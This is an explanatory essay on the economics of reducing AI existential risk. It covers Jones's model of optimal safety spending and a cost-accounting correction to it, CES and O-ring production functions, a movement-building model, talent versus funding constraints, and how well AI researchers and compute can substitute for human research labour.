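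Both arguments treat extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments act as if they value it that way. She generously puts US spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion and estimates that it lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That reduction saves about 4,000 lives on average, so the spending implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of what Jones uses after allowing for the delay before the danger comes. The value may be low partly because a country that deflects an asteroid also protects every other country, so each prefers to let others pay. Chevalier accepts that Jones may still be right about what governments ought to spend, but her figure is better evidence of what they will spend.

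A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objects that charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, so money spent at $10 million a life could save 2,000 times as many people elsewhere. The objection matters a great deal to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but it doesn't affect Jones's argument, which is about what people would pay for their own safety.

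### The risk function and the published results

To go beyond the rough calculation, Jones needs a formula for δ(x):

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is again the mitigable share, the fraction of that risk that money could remove. N people each spend x, and α sets how quickly their total spending removes the mitigable part. Since few people have an intuition about α, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on safety. With N set to 1, αN = −T ln(1 − ξ), or roughly ξT when ξ is small.

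The model does not separate labour from capital. A dollar buys the same amount of effort however much society spends, which assumes that researchers and computers are available at a constant price. Returns diminish only through the exponential curve.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones's optimum is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time:

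| Case | Published optimum, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk | Share of mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Half the risk (δ₀ = 0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Twice the risk (δ₀ = 2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Less of the risk is mitigable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Money is less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| Money is more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
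| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

The optimal budget is largest when spending is moderately effective. At a ξ of 0.2, spending reduces risk too little to justify a larger budget, and at 0.8 a smaller budget achieves most of the possible reduction. In the last row, Jones counts as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life, which triples what is at stake.

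He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the parameters from uniform distributions: δ₀ between 0 and 2 percent, φ between 0 and 1, ξ between 0 and 0.99, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and T between 5 and 20 years. The mean optimum was 8.1 percent of GDP. The optimum was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the draws and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let δ₀ range up to 10 percent, the mean rose to 20.7 percent and the share of draws with an optimum of zero fell to 12.8 percent.

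These numbers come from the March 2025 version. Jones repeated the calibration and simulation results in slides that August, and Gilson (2026) also reports a mean of slightly over 8 percent, with a third of cases at zero.

### When the best budget is zero

Zero is the best budget if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. At x = 0, the slope of the risk function is −αNφδ₀, so the first dollar isn't worth spending when

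u′(y) > αN · φδ₀ · βV

Dividing both sides by u′(y) leaves 1 on the left. On the right, φδ₀βV/u′(y) is the willingness to pay, or WTP, for removing all of the mitigable risk. Replacing αN by its approximation ξT gives Jones's condition for spending nothing:

ξT × WTP < 1

For the baseline, Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because someone with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger comes. After discounting, the adjusted value is about 120 years' consumption. The risk is 1 percent and half of it can be mitigated, so WTP is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's income, and ξT × WTP = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is well above 1, so by Jones's condition some spending is worthwhile. Spending would not be worthwhile if φ or ξ were a fifth as large, or if the risk were 0.1 percent. Chevalier's value of life would also reduce the product to 0.3.

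But at the baseline optimum, the representative person pays about four times what the protection is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' income if a life is valued at 120 years' income. The cost is also more than twice the 0.6 years' income that Jones gives as the value of removing all the mitigable risk. Jones reasons correctly in his introduction that someone who would pay about a year's income to escape a 1 percent risk entirely could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year for 10 to 20 years. The baseline optimum is a higher share of income than that, and it removes only a third of the risk.

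The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how much risk it removes, but he sets the benefit against a single year's cost. With all ten years' cost included, T drops out, and the condition for spending nothing becomes

ξ × WTP < 1

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is now worth only 0.3 years' GDP. The first dollar returns 42 cents, slightly more than the average but still a loss, so the best budget is zero. With φ and ξ at 0.5, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The rough calculation needs the same care, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, a one-time payment of about $1,000 per person.

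For the cases with a ten-year period, the correction makes every benefit ten times smaller relative to its cost, and a risk ten times as high would exactly offset it. The published 15.8 percent of GDP is therefore correct for a starting risk of 10 percent, and the published 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, counting one future generation justifies spending about 2.7 percent of GDP a year instead of 29.5 percent. In the simulations, the correction raises the share of draws in which spending nothing is best from 33 percent to about 85 percent, or to about half if the risk can be as high as 10 percent.

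So the case for a very large budget depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Those medians, combined with his values for φ and ξ, imply an optimal budget of between 8 and 16 percent of GDP a year, whereas his assumed risk of 1 percent implies spending nothing if only people alive today count.

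Surveys are weak evidence for so large a difference. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) lists several reasons to distrust this survey, including overconfidence, the framing of the questions, and people's tendency to misjudge small probabilities. It also quotes critics who say that the organizers wrote the questions from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that in a similar earlier survey, small changes in wording changed the answers by implausibly large amounts.

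### The missing evidence for ξ

The effectiveness of spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones does not derive ξ from any past programme. In his slides, Lashkari puts two question marks over the rough value of 0.01 for effectiveness. The corresponding figure at the published baseline optimum is 0.275, which is the main reason the model's result is so much larger than 1.8 percent.

The uniform distribution for ξ is also a stronger assumption than it seems, because in half of the draws a year's GDP removes at least half of the mitigable risk. Someone who didn't know even the order of magnitude of ξ, the kind of ignorance Cotton-Barratt had in mind, would give values between 0.001 and 0.01 as much weight as values between 0.1 and 1. They would find far more often that the best budget is zero.

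Jones may be too pessimistic in another respect. He adopts the exponential curve without arguing for it, and on that curve there are no cheap projects to fund first. If a year's GDP of $30 trillion removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, the first $100 billion removes about 0.001 points. If returns are instead logarithmic, with a scale of $1 billion, and a year's GDP still removes 0.25 points, the first $100 billion removes 0.11 points, about a hundred times as much. With the cost counted correctly, the best budget at a risk of 1 percent is then about 0.3 percent of GDP a year rather than zero. That is close to the $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, that Jones described in August 2025 as straightforward to justify. His more modest recommendation may therefore be sound, but the support for it comes from the shape of the curve at low spending, where his exponential curve is wrong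 if good projects are available.

Informed guesses about how much risk a given budget would remove vary widely. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion programme to remove at least 0.1 points of risk, while in Jones's baseline the same sum removes less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley's figure covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, which may account for some of the difference.

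Lashkari suggests that a decision-maker who distrusts all such probabilities might judge each budget by the worst case that seems possible. With Jones's ranges, the worst case is a 2 percent risk that money cannot reduce at all, so the best response is to spend nothing, even though planning for the worst may seem like a reason to spend more. Lashkari also points out that information about the danger will arrive over time. A one-period model fixes the whole decade's budget at the start, but a real government could spend a little, see whether the research was working, then decide how much more to spend.

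### Could society absorb the money?

A budget of 8.1 percent of US GDP would be about $2.5 trillion a year. Lashkari put all investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP when he wrote, so a safety budget of that size would have been about eight times as large. A column in DT Next puts current safety spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified, so reaching that level would require a more than three-thousandfold increase.

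It is unclear what the money would buy. In *I think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. Lashkari similarly argues that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so Jones cannot cleanly separate safety spending from the pace of AI. In his August slides, Jones asks which strategies would be effective and mentions slowing down, concentrating on narrow systems such as those for medical research, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

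Slowing AI down would at least avoid the problem of finding enough researchers. The 4 percent of GDP that the United States "spent" on Covid-19 was mostly lost output, and a country can forgo output without hiring anyone. The cost of slowing AI would be lost income, but Jones treats income as fixed, so his model would need another equation to include that cost.

If the money goes to research instead, the assumption of a constant price is hard to defend, because so much new funding would bid up researchers' pay. If their pay and the price of their equipment doubled, each dollar would buy half as much work, and α would be half as large. A second commenter on the EA Forum post fears that spending $100 billion a year on badly chosen projects would leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. The usual returns curves don't allow for this, because they assume that risk can only fall as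 spending rises.

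## Combining people and money

When a research field's budget grows faster than its supply of experienced researchers, the extra money can buy only computers, buildings, assistants and higher pay. A single total for spending doesn't show how much this limits the work, so a modeller splits spending into labour, L, meaning skilled people, and capital, K, meaning everything else that money buys. The output, Y, is the amount of safety work done, and it replaces x in a returns curve.

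### The CES function

The usual formula for combining the two is the CES function, whose name stands for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is productivity, a is the weight on capital, and ρ determines how readily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ), which is the same for every mix of people and money. The simplest choice is to measure both inputs relative to today's amounts, so that K = L = 1 today. The weight a is then today's output elasticity of capital, so if a is 0.5, 1 percent more capital produces about 0.5 percent more work.

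Three well-known production functions are special cases:

- **Linear.** When ρ is 1 the exponents disappear, leaving Y = A[aK + (1 − a)L]. The elasticity is infinite.
- **Cobb-Douglas.** At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down, because 1/ρ is infinite, but it approaches a limit. When ρ is tiny, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln K, so the bracket is close to 1 + ρ[a ln K + (1 − a) ln L]. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives K^a × L^(1−a), the bakery's formula. The elasticity is 1.
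- **Leontief.** As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the scarcer input dominates the bracket, and Y approaches A times the smaller of K and L. The elasticity is zero.

The table shows what happens to a field that gets more and more money but no more people, with A = 1, a = 0.5 and L fixed at 1.

| Function | σ | Y at K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 100 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Infinite | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
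| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
| CES with ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Leontief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the production function is linear, a shortage of researchers hardly matters to a rich funder, who could dismiss them all and still get half of what the capital would buy. With a Cobb-Douglas function, some people are essential, but money can always make up for having few of them, though it takes increasing amounts. Doubling output with the same people requires four times the capital. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same people with unlimited capital would produce at most twice as much as today. With a Leontief function, even the first extra dollar is wasted.

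The ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1, because K^ρ then shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches A(1 − a)^(1/ρ) × L. The ceiling's height depends heavily on σ. If a is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.26 times today's output when σ is 0.25 and 16 times when σ is 0.8, so a funder facing an elasticity of 0.8 may never notice it.

These differences also affect the risk. On the logarithmic returns curve fitted earlier, the risk is 10 percent with no work and 9 percent at Y = 1. Quadrupling K lowers it to 8.2 percent if the inputs combine linearly, 8.4 percent with Cobb-Douglas and 8.6 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. With Leontief, it stays at 9 percent whichever returns curve the modeller chooses.

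### Separating substitution from scale

All of these functions have constant returns to scale: quadrupling people and capital together quadruples the work. A modeller who doubts this can add an outer exponent, ν:

Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(ν/ρ)

Multiplying both inputs by 4 now multiplies output by 4^ν. If teams duplicate each other's work, ν is below 1. If a larger field lets people specialize or share an expensive laboratory, ν may be above 1. The exponent affects how much work a given mix produces but not how well one input replaces the other, so σ is unchanged.

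When only money has grown, a shortage of people is easy to confuse with crowding across the whole field. Suppose funding quadruples, the number of researchers stays the same and output rises by about 60 percent. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with constant returns to scale would explain this, because it multiplies output by 1.6. So would perfect substitution with ν = 0.5, which gives 2.5^0.5 = 1.58. If the field then quadruples its researchers as well, output rises from 1.6 to 4 on the first explanation, but only from 1.58 to 2 on the second. Recruitment is therefore a much better investment if people are the bottleneck than if the whole field is crowded. To tell which is true, a researcher needs data from a period or place in which the number of people changed too.

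The outer exponent, ν, can also lead to double counting. If the curve relating work to risk already accounts for problems getting harder, ν should cover only losses in doing the work, such as those from poor coordination.

### What counts as productivity

In safety work, better priorities can raise productivity, A, as when a team drops a weak project for one twice as useful. Better management can also raise it, as can a method that gets more from each experiment. Doubling A doubles output in every version of the function.

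Many improvements help one input more than the other. Good mentoring makes researchers more effective but does nothing for their computers, while a cheaper design for an air filter stretches the equipment budget. To represent this, the modeller gives each input its own productivity:

Y = [a(A_K × K)^ρ + (1 − a)(A_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Doubling A_L has the same effect on output as doubling the number of people. The next table starts from the field with plenty of money, where K is 4 and L is 1.

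| Function | Output at the start | People twice as productive | Capital twice as productive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 | 3.0 (+20%) | 4.5 (+80%) | 5.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.0 | 2.83 (+41%) | 2.83 (+41%) | 4.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.67 (+67%) | 1.78 (+11%) | 3.2 |
| Leontief | 1.0 | 2.0 (+100%) | 1.0 (no change) | 2.0 |

When money replaces people badly, almost all the benefit comes from helping the scarce input. Better tools for researchers then also make money more useful. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling A_L raises the marginal return to capital from 0.08 to 0.22, because each person can now put more equipment to use. With Cobb-Douglas, the distinction between the two kinds of productivity disappears, since either can be absorbed into A. A modeller who picks Cobb-Douglas for convenience has therefore assumed that it makes no difference which input a new method improves,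 apart from the weights. (AI systems that do research on their own are closer to a new kind of labour than to a better tool.)

### A movement that invests and recruits

So far we have taken K and L as given. Over several years, a group can change both by investing its money and recruiting people. Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, ask how it should do this. They have in mind effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. EA is a major source of funding for work on existential risk.

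The movement begins with some members and some money. At each moment it divides its members between direct work, which does good in the world, and movement building, which brings in new members. It divides its money between these two activities and investment. Sempere and Trammell consider two versions of the model. In the first, members can also "earn to give" (take an ordinary job and donate the pay), and the movement can hire outsiders. The second rules out both, so the movement can turn money into labour only by recruiting new members. They solve the first version for every date, but the second only for the distant future.

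The movement maximizes the discounted value of its direct work, D, over all future time:

∫ e^(−δt) × D^(1−η)/(1 − η) dt

As in the earlier family of returns curves, η is 0 when returns to direct work are linear and 1 when they are logarithmic (the formula then becomes ln D). The discount rate, δ, is the sum of any pure preference for the present and the yearly risks of expropriation, the movement losing its values, and existential catastrophe. Invested money earns a return r. Members leave or die at rate d, and the productivity of labour grows at rate γ, as it does in the wider economy.

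New members come from a recruitment function with two inputs, the money M and the labour N that the movement devotes to it. In the notation used above,

recruits per year = B[bM^ρ + (1 − b)N^ρ]^(λ/ρ)

where B is productivity and b the weight on money. Their main case has ρ below zero, so that money cannot replace recruiters beyond a certain point, and λ below 1, so that doubling both inputs less than doubles the recruits. Direct work has its own production function, with an elasticity that may be different.

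The results apply only to a "patient" movement, meaning one for which δ < r − γη. If investments earn 5 percent, productivity grows at 2 percent and returns are logarithmic, the movement is patient when δ is below 3 percent a year. A 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the coming decade would by itself add 2.2 percentage points to δ. If the risk were much higher, or if the chance of expropriation or of the movement losing its values added a few more points, δ would exceed 3 percent and the results would not apply.

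In the long run, a patient movement's membership approaches a constant size, although its spending keeps growing exponentially. Suppose, for example, that with unlimited money, N recruiters bring in 5 × √N new members a year, that a fifth of all members are recruiters, and that 5 percent of members leave each year. At 2,000 members, 400 recruiters bring in 100 people a year, exactly replacing the 100 who leave. A larger movement would lose more people than it gained. Even if every member recruited full-time, membership could not stay above 10,000.

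Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work grow at different rates, except by coincidence, so one of them eventually takes almost the whole budget. Sempere and Trammell say that this is the activity in which money substitutes better for labour. In the simple case with no productivity growth and both elasticities of substitution (σ) below 1, each activity's marginal return to money falls in proportion to spending raised to the power −1/σ. A patient movement lets that return fall at the rate r − δ, so spending on each activity must grow at σ × (r − δ). If r − δ is 4 percent, and σ is 0.75 in recruitment and 0.5 in direct work, spending grows by 3 percent a year on recruitment and 2 percent on direct work.

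The movement ends up in what they call a "Ponzi-esque" state if recruitment comes to take nearly all its spending. The name describes only the budget, since a constant share of members' labor still goes to direct work. With the growth rates above and equal spending at the start, recruitment takes 73 percent of the budget after a century and over 99 percent only after about 460 years. The change is so slow that the final budget split is of little use to a funder worried about the next 20 years.

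Their conclusion about earning to give is more tentative. When the movement can hire outsiders, it eventually has so much money relative to its membership that it prefers to pay outsiders and keep its members in direct work or recruitment. They infer that a patient movement would not want members earning to give in the long run even if hiring were impossible. They accept that earning to give can still be worthwhile early on, while money is short, and for people who earn far more than they could contribute by working directly.

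### Which assumptions produce the result

The constant membership depends on the recruitment function. Sempere pointed out in the comments that if recruits were proportional to √(M × N), the Cobb-Douglas case with σ = 1, a movement could grow forever by spending more on each recruiter. In the example above, the number of recruits needed to replace departures rises in proportion to membership, and a growing budget can supply them. Nobody knows which case better describes a movement of this kind. The EA Forum post *movement building and investing to give later* considers the possibility that much of the world's population can come to care about the long-term future only through slow contact with people who already do, and that money cannot convert them. That would mean a low elasticity in recruitment. The post's advice in that case is to invest for later only if future money will still be able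 to create new supporters efficiently.

A single headcount also leaves out much of how movements grow. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tracked how aware people are of a movement and how favourably they view it. Publicity that makes a movement widely known but disliked could raise L this year and reduce the number of people it can ever recruit. Another commenter, Daniel Eth, noted that visible achievements attract members, so direct work should also help recruitment. Trammell agreed that this might matter. The effect would favour direct work over explicit recruitment, though Sempere thought it unlikely to restore the case for earning to give.

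Michael Dickens objected that the model lets members drift away but not money, although wealthy members may take their fortunes with them when they leave. Trammell replied that this amounts to a lower return r, which does not change the qualitative results but makes the movement more likely to be impatient. With the numbers above, a loss of only 3 percent of the money each year would lower r from 5 to 2 percent and make r − γη zero. No movement with a positive discount rate would then be patient.

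A larger omission for existential risk, which Sempere and Trammell acknowledge, is that the movement can't noticeably lower the catastrophe rate, which is a fixed part of δ. Direct work in the model is like delivering malaria nets, in that it does good each year but leaves the next year's dangers unchanged. If direct work lowered δ, early work would protect all later years and be worth more than it is in the model. Sempere and Trammell also leave out research that makes later work more productive. Both omissions bias the model towards waiting.

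### Talent constraints and funding constraints

People in effective altruism have long argued over whether work on existential risk is "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained", that is, whether it would gain more from another capable person or from more money. The CES function turns this into a question with a numerical answer. One more unit of labour is worth

[(1 − a)/a] × (K/L)^(1/σ)

units of capital. With a at 0.5 and four times as much capital per person as before, an extra unit of labour is worth 1 unit of capital in the linear case, 4 with Cobb-Douglas and 16 at an elasticity of 0.5. With Leontief no amount of capital is worth as much, because more capital adds nothing.

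The claim that a field is talent-constrained therefore combines a claim about how much money there is per person with a claim about how poorly money substitutes for people. If funding per researcher has quadrupled and a good researcher is now worth 16 times as much equipment and computing as before, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If the researcher is worth only twice as much as before, the elasticity is 2 and the shortage of people is mild. People who believe a field is funding-constrained need not think that money is a good substitute for people. They may be looking at a part of the field where K/L is low, such as a subject that no large donor supports.

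A profit-seeking firm hires until another worker's pay equals what that worker adds, so a rise in wages relative to the price of equipment suggests that labor is becoming scarcer, and comparing that rise with the rise in K/L gives an estimate of σ. Charities' salaries are less useful for this. One commenter on Sempere and Trammell's post suggested that, at 2021 salaries, most people might have to give up 50 to 90 percent of what they could earn elsewhere to do direct work. If so, pay is a poor measure of what a researcher's work is worth. The commenter also noted that charities may deliberately keep pay low to select for commitment.

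Unfilled posts are ambiguous for a similar reason. An organization that advertises a job at $100,000 and finds nobody suitable may describe itself as talent-constrained. If the right person would come for $200,000, it lacks money, or the willingness to spend it. If no salary would attract a suitable applicant, it is short of talent. The vacancy is evidence of how the supply of people responds to pay, which is different from how well capital replaces them. A field could have a low elasticity of substitution and still grow easily if modest raises drew in many good researchers from elsewhere.

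Filling the post can also cost far more than the salary. Suppose the organization has ten employees on $100,000 and needs to offer $150,000 to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone's pay to match, the new employee costs $150,000 plus ten raises of $50,000, or $650,000 a year. It could pay only the newcomer more, but very unequal salaries may damage the culture of a small organization. The managers may reasonably leave the post empty, yet still be delighted if a suitable person accepted $100,000. Both sides of the debate could cite this organization, because it can't find the talent at its current salary and lacks the funds to offer a higher one.

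When an organization rejects many applicants but still has an empty senior post, another possible explanation is that L is really two inputs, junior and experienced researchers. Junior researchers may need supervision from experienced ones, with little substitution between the two groups. More money or more graduates would then help little until the field had trained or hired enough supervisors.

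The answer also changes with the supply of money. In March 2020, Trammell argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ratio of capital to labour in effective altruism would fluctuate, so donors could save for a time when money was scarce again. He and Sempere later concluded that he had been wrong, because in their model a patient movement's capital keeps growing relative to its membership. Another commenter, Charles He, thought that a long rise in share prices and the cryptocurrency boom explained the abundance of money better than the model did. One of the movement's largest donors was the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the same discussion, in November 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 90 percent of its value, and it went bankrupt a year later.

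That episode supports He's reading of 2021 and Trammell's original reason for saving, though it doesn't refute a model of the distant future. If K falls from 4 to 1, the marginal return to capital doubles under Cobb-Douglas, but rises more than sixfold at an elasticity of 0.5, where money is a poorer substitute for talent. Those most convinced that a rich field needs people rather than money should therefore expect the value of extra money to rise most sharply when funding falls, which gives them the strongest reason to keep a reserve.

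### When one weak link spoils the whole

A CES function measures people by quantity, so two mediocre researchers can stand in for one good one. In some safety work they cannot, because a single mistake ruins everyone else's effort. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a production function for such cases. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out capital and the size of the team, it is

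Y = A × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one task, measured as the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.95, output is 60 percent of its maximum. If one of them drops to 0.5, output falls to 32 percent, however good the other nine are.

In the O-ring function, improving any task helps, and it helps more when the others go well, whereas in a Leontief function only the scarcest input matters. Raising one task from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 15.5 percentage points if the other nine are at 0.9, but less than a tenth of a point if they are at 0.5. Kremer concluded that firms will tend to group highly skilled workers together. Capital also adds more to a careful team's output, because his full version multiplies the product by a power of capital. If that power is 0.5, doubling a team's equipment raises its output by 41 percent,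 while replacing a person at 0.5 with one at 0.95 raises it by 90 percent.

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are a plausible application. If each of ten procedures has a 99 percent chance of going right in a year, and any failure releases the virus, the chance of a year without a release is 90 percent. Better training that raises each procedure's chance to 99.9 percent raises the chance of a year without a release to 99 percent. If money is instead spent on a second laboratory of the original standard, the chance that neither has a release that year falls to 82 percent. In that case, more people and equipment make the world less safe, which no CES function with positive weights can represent.

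With many defences, a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Three independent barriers that each stop 90 percent of accidents let through one in a thousand. If safety required all three to work, about 27 percent would get through. When one working barrier is enough, adding a mediocre team still helps, and a funder with plenty of money but few experts can buy safety by paying for more barriers. This advantage depends on the barriers failing independently. If the same overworked expert designed all three, one misunderstanding could defeat them all, and people would again be the scarce input.

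## Replacing human researchers with AI and computing power

In the CES function, a funder with plenty of money and few researchers can buy more equipment but not more researchers. AI systems that do research change this, because a company can run copies of them on its chips, and each copy does some of a person's work. Capital then turns into labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write a company's total research labour as

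L = H + A × K/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K the computing power that runs AI researchers, c the computing power that each of them needs at the start, and A the efficiency of the software, which we can set to 1 at the start. A company with 100 people and enough chips for 900 AI researchers has an L of 1,000. If better software doubles A, L rises to 1,900 without a single new chip. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a society can accumulate computing power per person, which it can't do with human brains.

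AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas, for example by training a model with a new method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives AI research three inputs: human labour, the computing power that runs AI researchers (inference compute) and the computing power that runs experiments (experimental compute). This section is about how well AI researchers can replace people, and how much either can achieve without more experiments.

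### Research as a collection of tasks

Adding AI researchers to human ones, as the formula does, assumes that quantity can make up for quality. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Economists avoid this problem with a task-based model, which Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) applies to the whole economy. The model divides work into many small tasks. Machines or people can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest, and a CES function combines all the tasks into output.

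Once AI is fast, extending it to new research tasks saves far more time than speeding it up further. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and each stage has to wait for the one before. If AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, but people must still do the rest, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. If the AI becomes ten times faster again, the project still takes 10.09 days. If the AI instead takes over nine of the ten remaining days' work, still at 100 times human speed, the project takes just under 2 days, which is about 50 times faster than without AI.

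If tasks instead substitute freely for one another, the team could drop the slow tenth of the work, do more of the fast kind, and get 100 times as much done. Most research probably lies between these two cases. For example, a team can make up for weak experimental design by running more experiments, but only up to a point. The table shows how much faster research becomes at different elasticities of substitution between tasks, if the team divides its time optimally.

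| Elasticity between tasks | 90% of work 100 times faster | 90% of work 1,000 times faster | 90% of work instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 61 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 35 | 108 | 366 |
| 1 | 63 | 501 | No limit |
| Infinite | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

Tadepalli applies the model to AI research, with computing power in place of capital. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity between tasks, L human researchers with unlimited AI help can do the work of

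L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

unaided researchers, which gives the last column of the table. He uses a σ of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's model of automation, GATE, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times today's output at the bottom of that range and about 760,000 times at the top. Saying that human tasks will be a bottleneck therefore tells us little until somebody measures σ.

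When computing power is limited, further automation can also stop raising output. With σ at 0.61, 100 people and enough computing power for 900 AI researchers produce as much as about 420 unaided people when AI can do half the tasks, and as much as 1,000, the sum of the two, when it can do 90 percent. Automating more tasks beyond that point adds nothing, because the computing power would be spread so thinly that people would produce more by returning to some of the automated tasks. Korinek and Suh find the same threshold for the whole economy. Beyond it, labour and capital are perfect substitutes at the margin, and wages fall to what capital can earn doing the same work.

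To estimate how quickly the automated share grows, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before, and METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But he ranks tasks only by length, and his estimate uses 96 of METR's tasks. An expert might need only an afternoon to decide whether a set of test results shows that a system is safe, and an AI system that can write software for a week might still do this badly.

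### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour replaces experimental computing power. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. They estimated σ from how strongly computing power per researcher responded to pay relative to the price of computing power:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

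Here K is research computing power, H is staff, w is average pay and r is the rental price of computing power. The equation gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

The other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current models, because what works in a small model may fail in a big one. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power used to train a leading model. Adding training computing power to the equation gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from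 zero, which would mean that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

The two versions give different results because they use different prices. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. If researchers need computing power itself, the companies were shifting towards the cheaper input, as they would if it replaced labour well. But if researchers need large experiments, the growing share went to an input that was getting more expensive, as it would if the companies couldn't do without it.

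If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experimental computing power stays the same, and the two have equal weight in the CES function, research effort rises about 35-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 and not at all at an elasticity of zero. Whitfill and Wu think it is possible for AI to improve itself ever faster without new chips if the elasticity is above 1, depending on how fast new ideas become harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, this could happen only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers alone would set off the same acceleration, which they consider fairly implausible.

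The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption does little harm to the first estimate if the true ratio was steady. It is a serious problem for the second because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is supposed to be an input, at the same value every year. Once the equation controls for training computing power, the only variation left is in headcount, which includes cooks and salespeople as well as researchers. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

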